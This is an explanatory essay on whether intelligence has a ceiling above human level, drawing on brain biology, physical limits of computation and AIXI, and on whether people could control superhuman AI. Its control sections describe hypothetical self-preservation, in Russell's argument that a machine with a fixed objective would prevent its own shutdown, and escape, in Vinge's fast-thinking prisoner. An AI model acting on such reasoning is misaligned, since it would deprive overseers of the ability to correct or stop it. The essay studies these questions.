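# Can humans control intelligence at or above their own level, and does intelligence have a ceiling above human ability?

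## The two questions and the terms they use

Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is a hypothetical system far more capable than humans across nearly all cognitive tasks. Human-level AI, or artificial general intelligence (AGI), is a system about as capable as a typical person on most of those tasks. Two questions are central to the debate over both. Does anything in physics, biology, mathematics or the measured performance of machines put humans at or near the top of the scale of intelligence? Could people direct, correct and stop artificial systems that match or exceed them?

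The two questions need separate answers, because whether machines can surpass human intelligence does not settle whether people are safe from them. An operator can still lose control of a machine that is no more intelligent than they are, and a much more intelligent machine might still accept correction.

### Early statements

Both questions are nearly as old as the electronic computer. In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a talk for a BBC radio programme, Turing (1951) questioned the common belief that nobody can make a machine think for them. On another occasion, Turing said that a thinking machine "might think more intelligently than we do, and then where should we be?" He mentioned turning off the power at strategic moments to keep machines subservient. The computer scientist Stuart Russell quotes this passage in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI.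 They’re Wrong* (2019) and thinks Turing had little faith in that method.

By 1960 a checkers program that had learned for 10 to 20 hours could beat the person who wrote it. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960) used this example against a popular belief of the time, that nothing can come out of a machine except what people have put in, so a machine must always remain subject to its maker. Wiener rejected both the ceiling on machine ability and the conclusion about control that was drawn from it. He added that control can fail even when the machine is not superior. If it merely works faster than its operators, it can finish the job before they understand what it is doing, and then "we may not know, until too late, when to turn it off".

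The strong version comes from the statistician I. J. Good. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defines such a machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever, and holds that human survival depends on building one early. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better one, which could then design a better one still. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". The first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Whether that condition can be met is most of the question about control. The computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge later complained that Good had not pursued it. *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) argues that such a machine would be no more a human tool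 than humans are the tools of rabbits.

### Intelligence and "human level"

Intelligence here means the ability to achieve goals across a wide range of tasks and environments. The philosopher Vincent Müller similarly describes intelligent behaviour in *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2020) as complex behaviour conducive to reaching goals. Neither definition requires consciousness, feeling or a humanlike way of thinking.

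Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed a formal measure of intelligence in 2007. It scores an agent by its average performance over every task and environment that a computer could in principle simulate, with simpler ones counting for more. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report that Legg and Hutter co-wrote, uses this score as its standard. Nobody can compute the score exactly, but it is useful conceptually because it treats intelligence as a continuous quantity in which the human level has no special status.

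Not everyone accepts that intelligence can be placed on a single scale. The technology writer Kevin Kelly argued that it has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" means nothing. Russell replied that chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than humans, so by Kelly's reasoning humans are not smarter than chimpanzees, yet chimpanzees survive only because humans allow it. The reply seems right about control, since one system can dominate another without beating it at everything, but it does not show that a single number can describe any real system's intelligence. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* makes the related complaint that the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* shifts between three different conceptions of intelligence and never properly defines the word.

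"Human level" is slippery too. It can mean the median person, the best living expert or a large organisation, and the distances between these are enormous. A median adult cannot prove a research-level theorem or design a processor. A specialist can do one of the two, and a big company can staff both. Genewein and colleagues pin the words down as follows:

- AGI is a system at median human level on most cognitive tasks.
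- ASI is a system that outperforms large groups of experts on virtually all tasks and domains of human activity. As an illustration they imagine tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working for ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010. An ASI would reliably do better, and in perhaps a tenth of the time or less.

The definition of ASI includes a date because the human baseline rises as people get better tools. Without a date, people who could build an ASI and hand it the problem would match ASI by definition. A system that matches experts in every area but exceeds them in none falls between the two definitions. Good's ultraintelligent machine had to beat only the cleverest individual, which is easier than beating a research field. People who disagree over whether "superhuman AI" is possible may just be using different human baselines.

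A real system's ability varies by task, so no single point on any of these scales describes it. AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, are each superhuman in one domain and useless outside it. Language models can process several books in seconds, but Genewein and colleagues list continual learning, very long tasks and robust planning among the models' current weaknesses. Researchers call such an uneven profile jagged. The first system to match the median human on most tasks will therefore already be far above that level on many.

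Bostrom distinguished three forms that superintelligence could take. The Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site with its own reference wiki, restates them:

- A speed superintelligence, in EA Forum's *Speed superintelligence*, can do what a typical human mind can do, but much faster.
- A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects. According to EA Forum's *Collective superintelligence*, their joint performance across many very general domains vastly outstrips that of any current cognitive system.
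- A quality superintelligence, in EA Forum's *Quality superintelligence*, is at least as fast as a human mind and qualitatively much more intelligent.

*Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group post on Bostrom's chapter, draws a parallel with a better baker, who may bake a cake faster, bake more cakes or bake better ones. Vinge drew part of the same distinction in 1993, using "weak superhumanity" for a human-equivalent mind running at a higher clock speed and "strong superhumanity" for something more. He doubted that speed alone could turn the first into the second, since a dog's mind run very fast for a thousand years of dog life might never arrive at a single human insight.

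### Three claims about a ceiling

A ceiling is a level of intelligence that no system can exceed, or that a given kind of hardware or method cannot exceed. People who say that intelligence does or doesn't have a limit may be making any of three claims.

The boldest claim about a ceiling on intelligence is that intelligence can keep rising until it reaches a physical limit, such as the speed of light or the energy that computation requires. A more moderate claim is that something else stops it earlier, such as the difficulty of the problems or shrinking returns on computing power, but still far above any human or human organisation. The third claim is that the ceiling lies near humans, so machines will level off at about the ability of a person or a little beyond.

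A ceiling on intelligence would reassure people worried about superintelligence only if it were close to human level. Russell describes an argument he has heard at conferences or read in articles, that no physical quantity can be infinite, so intelligence must be finite and the worry is overblown. The first two claims may well be true, but the conclusion does not follow, because a finite ceiling could still be far above human ability. Russell also cites one of the few institutional statements that point to a low ceiling, a report by the AI100 organisation that described superhuman robots as not on the horizon "or probably even possible". He found no argument for this in the report, and asked what evidence could show that no physically possible arrangement of atoms outperforms the human brain. Genewein and colleagues think a plateau at or near human intelligence is unlikely, at least for collectives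 of AI systems. That qualification matters because a limit on a single system would not limit a million of them working together.

A ceiling for one method of building AI differs from a ceiling for intelligence. Genewein and colleagues take seriously the possibility that the current method, training large models on mostly human data, will reach its limits by the end of the decade. They also discuss an "abstraction barrier", the hypothesis that systems trained on human concepts cannot form new ones from raw data. Progress might then stall near human level, but this would show only the limits of that method.

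### What control consists of

Control is people's ability to direct, correct and stop a system, even when it would otherwise act differently. That last condition distinguishes control from alignment, which is the match between a system's aims and those its developers or users want it to have. A well-aligned system does what people want without being forced, so its good behaviour alone does not show whether they could have forced it. Corrigibility, a system's disposition to let people correct it or shut it down, falls between control and alignment.

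The three parts of control can fail separately. Wiener illustrated a failure of setting with a machine trained on war games. If the scoring rules differ from what the country really wants, the machine may win on points while sacrificing national survival. To illustrate a failure of correcting, he imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum output. The owner can halt the line at any moment, but he goes bankrupt because he learns about the huge stock of unsaleable bottles six months too late. The switch works, but the owner lacks the information to use it in time. Wiener compared this to ataxia, a condition in which patients with sound muscles fall over because they cannot sense the position of their body.

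Russell argues that a superintelligent machine with a fixed objective will foresee being switched off and act in advance to prevent it, since it cannot reach the objective once it is off. Survival is then an instrumental goal, which an agent pursues because it helps with something else, rather than a final goal, which it pursues for its own sake. Instrumental convergence is the broader claim that agents with very different final goals have reason to pursue the same instrumental goals, such as survival and resources.

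Control also comes in degrees. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, define it more widely than most writers on AI, as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. To have it, in their account, a person or group must:

- be able to set goals and change them;
- run a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening;
- have enough capacity to deal with whatever disturbs the plan;
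- keep the goals of the parts sufficiently in line with the goals of the whole.

People can lose control at one level while keeping it at another. For example, a company might lose control of one AI agent but still control the network where the agent runs. Control also varies by party, since a developer may be able to command a system that its users or a neighbouring government cannot.

Under this wide definition, people can lose control through disruption alone, without any machine gaining it, and they can lose it to systems far below superintelligence. Chin and colleagues say that the potential for this has existed for a long time. The definition is useful for correcting stories in which control vanishes in a single moment, but it also makes loss of control so common that one instance is little evidence of whether people could stop a system much more capable than themselves.

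### Four combinations of answers

With both questions reduced to yes or no, which flattens the degrees just described, there are four possible worlds.

| | People can control the systems | People cannot control the systems |
|---|---|---|
| Ceiling near human level | AI is a vast, cheap workforce of roughly human ability. The hard problems are who owns it, who directs it and who loses work. | No single system far outthinks its overseers, but speed, numbers or dependence put the systems beyond correction. People can work out what went wrong, perhaps too late to undo it. |
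| No ceiling near human level | Good's hope: machines do research and engineering that no human could, on human instructions. Whoever gives the instructions has enormous power. | The future depends on what the systems aim at, and people keep only what those aims leave them. |

According to the orthogonality thesis, which Russell takes from Bostrom, more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. If this is true, the bottom right-hand world is more alarming, because great intelligence would not guarantee good aims.

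The top right-hand world gets less attention than it deserves. A ceiling at human level would help with control in one way, because no system could produce work that the most able people couldn't understand. Wiener was willing to suppose that people can always understand the machines they build sooner or later, but he worried that they would understand a machine only after it had finished, too late to steer it. Vinge gave the extreme example of a prisoner who thinks a million times faster than the jailers. One day for the jailers is then about 2,700 years for the prisoner, who doesn't need to think better than they do to find a way out.

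The number of AI systems also matters, because operators can copy a trained system at will. Genewein and colleagues estimate conservatively that the computing cost of a fixed AI workload falls at least fourfold a year. At that rate, a job that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and a little under $1,000 in ten, even if the best systems became no more capable. The trend may not last, and the most capable models may need far more computing power, but even a few more years of falling costs would result in many more human-level AI workers than people could monitor individually.

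"Near human level" might also mean near the level of the best humans. If the ceiling were at the level of the best mathematician or the most persuasive negotiator, AI systems that reached it would still be more capable than almost everyone overseeing them.

Even if intelligence has no ceiling near human ability, people might still be able to control a far more capable system, either because it is corrigible or because they can confine it. Vinge reports that the engineer Eric Drexler believed confinement would work, but Vinge disagreed.

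Nobody has yet been able to examine a superintelligence, so all the evidence on both questions is indirect. Physics and mathematics can set upper bounds on every possible system, but those bounds may be too high to be informative about any system people will build. Test results can show that human ability is not the limit for a task, if a machine beats the best humans at it, but a machine's failure shows only that one method has not worked so far. Theorems about control apply only where their assumptions hold. Experiments in which a weak supervisor oversees a stronger model use stand-ins for both the human and the more intelligent system, and the cases where people have lost control of working AI agents involve systems well below human level. People have long controlled other people, but human minds run at similar speeds and cannot be copied. Expert opinion covers every part of both questions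 but is the least reliable evidence. Good, for example, thought it more likely than not that an ultraintelligent machine would exist before 2000. Vinge said in 1993 that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence came before 2005 or after 2030.

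## Physical and biological limits on brains and computers

The human brain is the best-studied example of general intelligence, so the limits on its size and speed are evidence about where a ceiling might be. Any of these limits that apply to all matter will also constrain machines, but those specific to living cells in a skull are very little evidence about what machines can do.

### What sets the human brain apart

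Brain size alone does not explain human intelligence. Douglas Fox notes in *The Limits of Intelligence* (Scientific American, 2011) that a cow's brain is over 100 times the size of a mouse's, yet the cow is no smarter. Biologists long preferred the encephalization quotient, which divides an animal's brain mass by the mass expected for its body size. Humans score about 7.5, bottlenose dolphins 5.3 and oxen 0.5. But the quotient ranks capuchin monkeys above the more capable great apes, and the African elephant level with the squirrel.

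The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel counts neurons instead. She turns brain tissue into a uniform soup of cell nuclei, stains the ones that come from neurons and counts samples under a microscope. *The elephant brain in numbers* (Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues, 2014) applied this method to one adult male African elephant and found 257 billion neurons, three times the human total. However, 97.5% were in the cerebellum, a region at the back of the brain that helps coordinate movement. The elephant's cerebral cortex has twice the mass of a human's but only 5.6 billion neurons, compared with about 16 billion in the human cortex.

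Estimates of how many neurons whales have are disputed. Mortensen, Pakkenberg and colleagues (2014), in *Quantitative relationships in delphinid neocortex*, estimated from sampled slices of tissue that the long-finned pilot whale has over 37 billion neurons in its neocortex, more than any other mammal studied, including humans. If that is right, either neuron count is a poor guide to intelligence or pilot whales are much more intelligent than people think. Avelino-de-Souza, Patzke and colleagues (2025), in *Cellular Composition of the Brain of a Northern Minke Whale*, used the soup method, which counts cell nuclei in dissolved tissue. They found 3.2 billion cortical neurons in the minke whale, where slices had given 12.8 billion, and concluded that the earlier whale counts were gross overestimates. However, they studied only half the brain of one whale, and their figure of about 3 billion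 for the pilot whale is a prediction.

The human neuron counts are also uncertain. The standard total of 86 billion comes from four men's brains. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, calculates that this sample supports an average between 73 and 99 billion, while a later study of five women gives 61 to 73 billion. For the cortex alone, *The uniqueness of the human brain* reports three studies in which individual counts ranged from about 7 billion to 32 billion. Even the lowest of these exceeds the elephant's 5.6 billion, so the ranking of species probably still holds. But people in the same study differed by a factor of two or more, so neuron count alone is unlikely to determine a person's intelligence.

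Humans have so many cortical neurons because they are large primates. In most mammals, larger brains have bigger and more sparsely packed neurons, but in primates most neurons stay small. Doubling the mass of a primate brain roughly doubles its number of neurons, whereas doubling the mass of a rodent brain adds only 60%. A rodent with 86 billion neurons would need a brain weighing 45 kilograms. *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution* finds that the human brain follows the same scaling rules as other primate brains and is remarkable only for its total number of neurons. Those rules don't limit brains to human size, so something else must explain why the human brain is no bigger, most likely the disadvantages of a larger one.

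### Food and birth

The brain makes up about 2% of a person's weight but uses 20% of the body's energy at rest. *Scaling of Brain Metabolism with a Fixed Energy Budget per Neuron* attributes this simply to the large number of neurons humans have, each of which uses about the same amount of energy. In *The Physical Limits to Genius*, Scientific American's updated version of Fox's article, Herculano-Houzel says that gorillas, orangutans and chimpanzees reached the limit of what they could eat. Their brains have 20 to 40 billion neurons and use about 9% of their calories, and they may forage for eight hours a day. She thinks human ancestors escaped this limit by cooking, which extracts more energy from food.

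*Human Brain Expansion during Evolution Is Independent of Fire Control and Cooking* disputes her explanation because the model behind it uses foraging yields from ten mostly plant-eating primates and leaves out the meat and fat in early human diets. Either way, the food supply was the constraint, and most people today no longer face it. At the same energy use per neuron, another 86 billion neurons would need about 20 watts, or a little over 400 kilocalories a day, roughly the energy in a large sandwich.

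A baby's head also has to fit through its mother's pelvis. The anthropologist Sherwood Washburn called this the obstetrical dilemma, because large heads favour a wide birth canal but walking upright favours a compact pelvis. He argued that humans cope by giving birth early in the brain's development. A human newborn's brain is 28% of the size of its mother's, compared with an average of 43% in other primates, according to *Take it to the limit*.

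Researchers dispute most of this. *An evolutionary genomic perspective on preterm birth, genome editing, and pregnancy* describes a rival hypothesis that birth happens when the mother's metabolism can no longer support a growing fetus. Some studies also found that wide hips do not increase the energy needed for walking. Grunstra, Betti and colleagues (2023), in *There is an obstetrical dilemma*, reply that reanalyses of the same data show a weak increase, and that a wider birth canal raises the risk of pelvic floor disorders. Torres-Tamayo, Schlager and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative primate analysis shows that humans are not unique*, modelled in three dimensions how the newborn's head fits through the mother's pelvis. They found that humans have the tightest fit of any ape, but that in squirrel monkeys the newborn's head is larger than the pelvic opening.

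The dispute matters less for the ceiling on intelligence than for obstetrics, because the pelvis limits the size of the head at birth and most of the human brain's growth comes afterwards. A caesarean section removes that limit.

### Thicker axons or smaller neurons

Signals also have further to travel in a bigger brain. Neurons send them along fibres called axons, and thicker axons are faster. *The brain timewise* reports that speed rises in proportion to diameter in axons with a fatty sheath of myelin, but only with the square root of diameter in bare ones. Doubling the width of a bare axon therefore makes it about 40% faster, but doubles its energy use and quadruples its volume. The extra volume pushes everything else further apart, which lengthens the delays again. Fox gives the example of the corpus callosum, the bundle of axons that joins the two hemispheres. If it grew enough to keep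 a larger brain equally well connected with no added delay, it would push the hemispheres so far apart that the gain would disappear.

Brains have a few thick axons and many thin ones. Signals between the human hemispheres take from 3 to 300 milliseconds. *Scaling Principles of White Matter Connectivity* finds that, even with mostly thin axons, wiring takes up about a third of the cerebrum in small primates and 48% in humans, while long-range connections become relatively scarcer. Large brains also divide into more specialised areas. The neurobiologist Mark Changizi told Scientific American that this is mostly a way to cope with the shortage of connections, though people once thought it was a mark of intelligence.

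The alternative is to make neurons smaller and pack them closer together, but noise limits how small they can get. An axon's electrical pulse depends on ion channels, protein gates that heat alone can open. A thick axon has so many channels that stray openings average out, but in a very thin one a single stray opening can set off a false pulse.

Faisal and Laughlin (2007) simulated the effect in *Stochastic Simulations on the Reliability of Action Potential Propagation in Thin Axons*. False pulses became exponentially more frequent as the axon narrowed, and they disrupted communication below a diameter of about 0.08 to 0.1 micrometres. At 0.2 micrometres, the average width of some very common axons in the cerebellum, about one false pulse occurred each second. The timing of real pulses also became less precise as they travelled, so a pulse that carried 3.5 bits of information at the start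 carried about 2.6 after two millimetres.

Laughlin gave Fox a higher limit, 0.15 to 0.2 micrometres. Part of the difference is probably in how the limit is defined, since as axons get thinner, false pulses appear before they become frequent enough to swamp the signal. All these figures come from models, because recording inside such thin axons is very difficult. By any of these figures, the thinnest axons in the brain are already close to the limit, so there is little left to gain from evolving thinner ones.

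Fox suggests that physics may prevent the brain from evolving into an ever more powerful thinking machine. Laughlin doubts that there is a hard limit like the speed of light: "It's more likely you just have a law of diminishing returns". On this view, a better brain would be possible, but its benefits wouldn't justify the extra energy it needed in an animal that has to find its own food.

### Room above the best humans

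Bostrom has a different explanation for why human intelligence stopped where it did. In *Superintelligence* he argues that humans are probably the least intelligent species capable of starting a technological civilisation, and nowhere near the most intelligent that biology allows. Natural selection raises intelligence slowly, while technology, once started, takes only a few thousand years to produce cities and computers. The first species intelligent enough to start a technological civilisation will therefore be wondering about its own intelligence before evolution has had time to make it much more intelligent.

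The argument is plausible but has a gap. Humans with roughly modern anatomy lived for about 300,000 years, nearly all of that time without farming. If more intelligence had benefited foragers on balance, selection had time to favour it. Human brains may instead have reached a point where the drawbacks of more intelligence outweighed its benefits for foragers. That would weaken Bostrom's account of the timing, but it wouldn't mean humans are near a ceiling, because the best brain for a forager with limited food need not be the best brain possible.

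Neither account shows how far intelligence could exceed the human level. The physicist Stephen Hsu tried to estimate this in 2014 from ordinary genetic variation. If 10,000 genetic variants each have a small effect on intelligence, and those effects simply add up, then each person's genes are like 10,000 coin tosses, with heads for the favourable version. The average person has 5,000 heads, and the standard deviation is 50. Someone with all 10,000 would be 100 standard deviations above average, or more than 1,000 IQ points.

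Critics first question whether the small effects of many gene variants can simply be added up. Geneticists find that this works fairly well within the range of existing people, but nobody has tested it far outside that range. Variants that help separately may not help together, and some may do harm elsewhere in the body. In support of Hsu, breeders have made chickens grow far faster than their ancestors did, but the birds often have bad legs and weak hearts, the kind of harm his critics expect. Some of the statistical link between genes and test scores also reflects family and social environment.

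Another objection is that selecting embryos for intelligence would achieve little in practice. Karavani, Zuk and colleagues calculated in 2019 that using the genetic scores then available to pick the best of ten embryos would gain only about 2.5 IQ points. But this figure reflects the limits of current prediction and has no bearing on how much intelligence the best combination of genes could produce.

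There is little reason to trust the figure of 100 standard deviations, and an IQ of 1,000 has no clear meaning because IQ ranks people against a population. But even a much smaller gain would put the ceiling above the human level. In the coin model, the luckiest of 8 billion people would have about 5,320 heads. If the effects kept adding up to 5,500 heads and then stopped completely, a person with 5,500 heads would still be more intelligent than anyone alive. So unless the gains run out exactly at the level of the best people, even brains made of ordinary human parts could be better than any that have existed.

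### Neurons against other hardware

Computers don't have to forage, fit through a birth canal or send signals through protein gates, but they have their own noise problem. Fox warned in 2011 that once transistors, the switches in computer chips, shrank to about 10 nanometres, a single stray boron atom could make one unreliable. Chipmakers have since changed the transistor's shape and largely removed such atoms from the part that matters most. Engineers can start again with a different design, whereas evolution can only modify existing animals.

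Computers have also improved much faster than brains. According to estimates in Scientific American, brains in the human lineage grew from perhaps 40 billion neurons to 86 billion over more than a million years. Genewein and colleagues estimate that computing power per dollar has grown by a factor of about 1.5 a year for six decades, which compounds to a factor of nearly 40 billion.

| | Human brain | Computer hardware |
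|---|---|---|
| Signal speed | Under 1 metre a second in thin axons, up to about 120 in the thickest | About 200 million metres a second in optical fibre, and similar in good cables |
| Switching | At most a few hundred pulses a second in most neurons | Billions of times a second |
| Power | About 20 watts | Around 1 gigawatt for the largest AI data centres |
| Volume | About 1.35 litres | One or more warehouses |

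The low figure for axons comes from *Difference in axon diameter and myelin thickness*, which modelled axons measured in mice and got 0.3 to 0.6 metres a second. Signals in optical fibre travel more than a million times faster than those in even the fastest human axons. In the 3 milliseconds that the quickest signals take to cross between the brain's hemispheres, a signal in optical fibre covers 600 kilometres, so a machine that wide could send signals from end to end in the same time. In practice the delays would be longer, because routing takes time and the narrow wires inside chips are slower than fibre. Even so, the delays that make large brains inefficient are a much smaller problem for large computers.

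Data centres have a similarly large advantage over brains in available power. At 20 watts per brain, a gigawatt would run 50 million brains. Cooling, money and the electricity grid limit data centres, but at a far larger scale than the skull limits a brain.

### The bounds set by physics

Physics does limit every possible computer, including ones that nobody has thought of yet. In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, showed that erasing one bit of information must release a minimum amount of heat:

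E = kT ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin, and T is the temperature. At body temperature, 310 kelvin, erasing one bit takes at least about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. A brain running on 20 watts can therefore erase at most about 7 × 10²¹ bits a second.

*Human Brain/Cloud Interface* cites a range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁶ operations a second for the brain's raw computing power. Landauer's limit allows 700,000 times as many bit erasures a second as the top of that range, and 700 million times as many as the bottom. These ratios overstate the gap because they count each operation as one erasure, while multiplying two numbers in an ordinary circuit may erase hundreds or thousands of bits. At 1,000 bits per operation, the limit would still be 700 times the highest estimate.

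These estimates are rough. In a 2020 report for the funder Open Philanthropy, Joseph Carlsmith thought 10¹⁵ operations a second would probably be enough to match the brain, but he gave up to a 10% chance that it would take more than 10²¹. In that unlikely case, brains would already be close to the thermodynamic limit. Even then, machines could do more computation than a brain by using more than its 20 watts. Landauer's limit also applies only to erasing information, and in 1973 Charles Bennett showed that a computer could in principle avoid erasure by making each step reversible.

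Other bounds come from quantum mechanics and relativity, and they are vastly higher:

- Hans Bremermann argued in the 1960s that a system's mass limits how fast it can process information. The maximum is mc²/h, where m is the mass, c the speed of light and h Planck's constant, or about 1.4 × 10⁵⁰ bits a second per kilogram.
- Jacob Bekenstein showed in 1981 that a region of given size and energy can hold only a finite amount of information. For a sphere with the mass and volume of a human brain, the maximum is about 2.5 × 10⁴² bits.
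- Seth Lloyd worked out in 2000 what an "ultimate laptop" of one kilogram and one litre could do. It could perform about 5 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second on about 10³¹ bits. To get there it would have to turn all its mass into energy, so it would be less like a laptop than a nuclear explosion.

Lloyd's figure is more than 10³⁴ times the highest of the brain estimates in *Human Brain/Cloud Interface*. Heat, materials and cost will keep real computers far below it. Computation therefore has a physical ceiling, but this does not support the idea that the ceiling is near human level.

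### Computation is not intelligence

All these bounds count operations, and a system can perform an enormous number of operations without being intelligent. Elephants, for example, have three times as many neurons as people, and a data centre that used its gigawatt to multiply random numbers would achieve nothing. What a system achieves with its computation depends on its algorithms and what it has learned. Mathematics provides a formal upper bound on intelligence, but physics has no formula for converting operations into intelligence. Far more computation is available than human-level intelligence requires, so any ceiling near human level would have to come from the difficulty of using computation well.

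Brains are also still very efficient in some ways. A honeybee, with a brain of about a milligram, can find its way through mazes about as well as a mammal. A child learns to talk from perhaps 100 million words or fewer, while large language models train on trillions. The comparison on energy is less clear. Nvidia's H100, an AI chip from 2022, performs about 10¹⁵ low-precision operations a second on 700 watts. If the brain performs between 10¹³ and 10¹⁶ operations a second, its energy efficiency is between a third of the chip's and about 350 times the chip's.

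Machines may well struggle to match the brain on 20 watts, but a superintelligence could be built to use more power. If brains really are much more efficient than today's chips, then those chips are far from the physical limit on efficiency.

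## Mathematical limits on any reasoner

The best-known formal bound on intelligence itself comes from Legg and Hutter's measure of an agent's average performance.

### The highest possible score

In symbols, an agent π has the score

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

The sum covers every environment μ that a computer could in principle simulate. An environment combines a world with a task, since it responds to the agent's actions with observations and rewards. V(π, μ) is the total reward agent π can expect in μ, with a maximum of 1. K(μ), the environment's complexity, is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates it. Every extra bit halves the environment's weight, so one with a 10-bit program counts 1,024 times as much as one that needs 20 bits.

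AIXI, which Hutter defined in 2000, is the agent with the highest possible score. It treats every computable environment as a hypothesis and starts by giving each one its weight from the formula. After each observation, it uses Bayes' rule to raise the weight of the hypotheses that predicted it and lower the rest. Before each action, it finds the plan with the highest expected reward across all the hypotheses and takes that plan's first step. It needs no separate rule for when to explore, because a plan's expected reward already includes any later reward that an experiment would help it get.

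No agent can beat AIXI's weighted average performance over all environments, although Genewein and colleagues point out that a more specialised system may beat it on a particular set of tests. AIXI's method of prediction also makes the fewest mistakes on average, so there is a limit to how much any reasoner can learn from a given amount of data.

By this definition intelligence has a ceiling, though no machine can reach it. AIXI is uncomputable, because computing it would require knowing which of infinitely many programs eventually produce an answer and which run forever. Real programs can approximate it and improve with more computing power, but the brute-force versions need very rapidly increasing amounts of computing power to improve steadily. The mathematics gives no reason to think that a person's score would be close to AIXI's.

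Even a score close to the maximum could leave a lot of room for improvement. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) notes that a system's reliability can't exceed 100%, but its average time between failures can grow without limit. A system that gets 99.99% of tasks right scores less than one percentage point higher than one that gets 99% right, but it goes a hundred times as long between failures.

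### Objections to the measure

The length of the shortest program depends on the programming language, technically called the reference machine. Translating from one language to another adds at most a fixed number of bits. Mathematicians can often ignore that number, but it matters here because 100 extra bits reduce an environment's weight by a factor of about 10³⁰. Jan Leike and Hutter showed in 2015 that a contrived reference machine can put almost any computable agent near the top or bottom of the scale. It can even make AIXI repeat one pointless routine forever because AIXI wrongly predicts that it will be punished if it stops.

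This is a serious problem for ranking real systems by their scores, but it matters less for whether intelligence has a ceiling, since there is a maximum whichever machine one picks. Someone could put humans near the top only by choosing a language with a preference for humans built in.

Another objection is that almost none of the tasks in the sum matter to anyone. Genewein and colleagues consider limiting it to tasks of current or future human interest, but a strict limit would invalidate many of AIXI's guarantees. Such a limit would probably also raise the human score, since people have had a lot of practice at the things they care about. How close that score would be to the maximum depends on the tasks and can't be worked out from the formula.

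### No free lunch

In 1997 David Wolpert and William Macready proved that if every possible problem counts equally, all search methods that never test the same option twice do equally well on average. Blind guessing therefore does as well as the most sophisticated strategy. This seems to rule out general intelligence, because a superintelligence that did better than guessing on some problems would do worse on others.

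Suppose an agent has seen twenty zeros in a row and must guess whether the next digit is 0 or 1. Of the possible sequences that start with those twenty zeros, exactly as many continue with a 1 as with a 0. If all sequences are equally likely, the past digits carry no information about the next one, and either guess has a 50% chance of being right.

The usual reply is that the world has regularities, and agents that look for them do better than agents that don't. The Legg-Hutter score includes this assumption in its weights. "All zeros" has a much shorter program than "twenty zeros, then a one", so it gets much more weight. Nobody can prove that simple patterns are more likely, but if they weren't, science and ordinary learning would be useless too.

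The no-free-lunch theorems don't support a ceiling near human level. If they applied to the real world, humans would be no more intelligent than worms. Humans do better than worms because the world has patterns, and something else could do better than humans for the same reason.

### When extra ability buys little

A stronger argument for diminishing returns comes from problems whose difficulty grows faster than any likely improvement in machines. The travelling salesman problem is to find the shortest route through a set of cities. The best methods that guarantee the right answer take roughly 2ⁿ steps for n cities, according to computer scientist Lance Fortnow's post *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) on the blog Computational Complexity. Each added city doubles the work. Since a million is about 2²⁰, a machine a million times faster can handle only about 20 more cities in the same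 time, and one a trillion times faster can handle about 40 more.

However, that much computation is needed only in the worst case, and only to guarantee the perfect answer. In 2006 researchers found the shortest route through one set of 85,900 points from a chip design and proved it was the shortest. Good approximate methods come within 0.1% of the shortest route for nearly two million cities. Genewein and colleagues make the same point about hardness limits in general. In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Francis Heylighen (2026) argues that no physical computer could evaluate every outcome of a realistic decision, because the combinations multiply too fast. He is probably right, but people can't evaluate every outcome either, and some of their decisions are still better than others. A machine could make better decisions than people do without evaluating every outcome.

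The calculation also treats ability as speed, but a more intelligent reasoner might find a better method. For 20 cities, there are about 6 × 10¹⁶ routes to check. A method from 1962 takes around 400 million steps, which is more than a hundred million times fewer. Extra speed doesn't help much once nobody can find a better method, and it is hard to know when that has happened.

A recent example is the exponential time hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed in 1999. It concerns 3-SAT, the problem of setting true-or-false variables to satisfy a list of conditions on up to three variables each. The hypothesis holds that every method for solving 3-SAT needs time that grows exponentially with the number of variables. In October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that an AI model had disproved it. Fortnow had not verified the proof but thought it safe to assume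 that the hypothesis was false. The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026) reports that Impagliazzo and Paturi are helping to organise an independent review.

If the proofs hold up, machines have shown that a limit many researchers relied on was wrong. But the improvement is tiny. The exponent falls from a multiple of n to a multiple of n log log n / √(log n). With logarithms to base 2 and a multiple of 1, the new exponent would fall to half of n only for a problem with 2²⁵⁶ (about 10⁷⁷) variables. The new method does not help with the travelling salesman problem. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) shows that many results based on the old hypothesis survive in slightly weaker form under another hypothesis, from 1990, which still looks plausible.

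Whether the travelling salesman problem can be solved quickly depends on P versus NP, the question of whether computers can quickly solve every problem whose answers they can quickly check. Basu and Sabin (2026), in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets*, still treated the question as open on 28 November 2026. Most computer scientists expect the answer to be no. If the answer were yes and came with a practical method, it would remove much of the case for diminishing returns.

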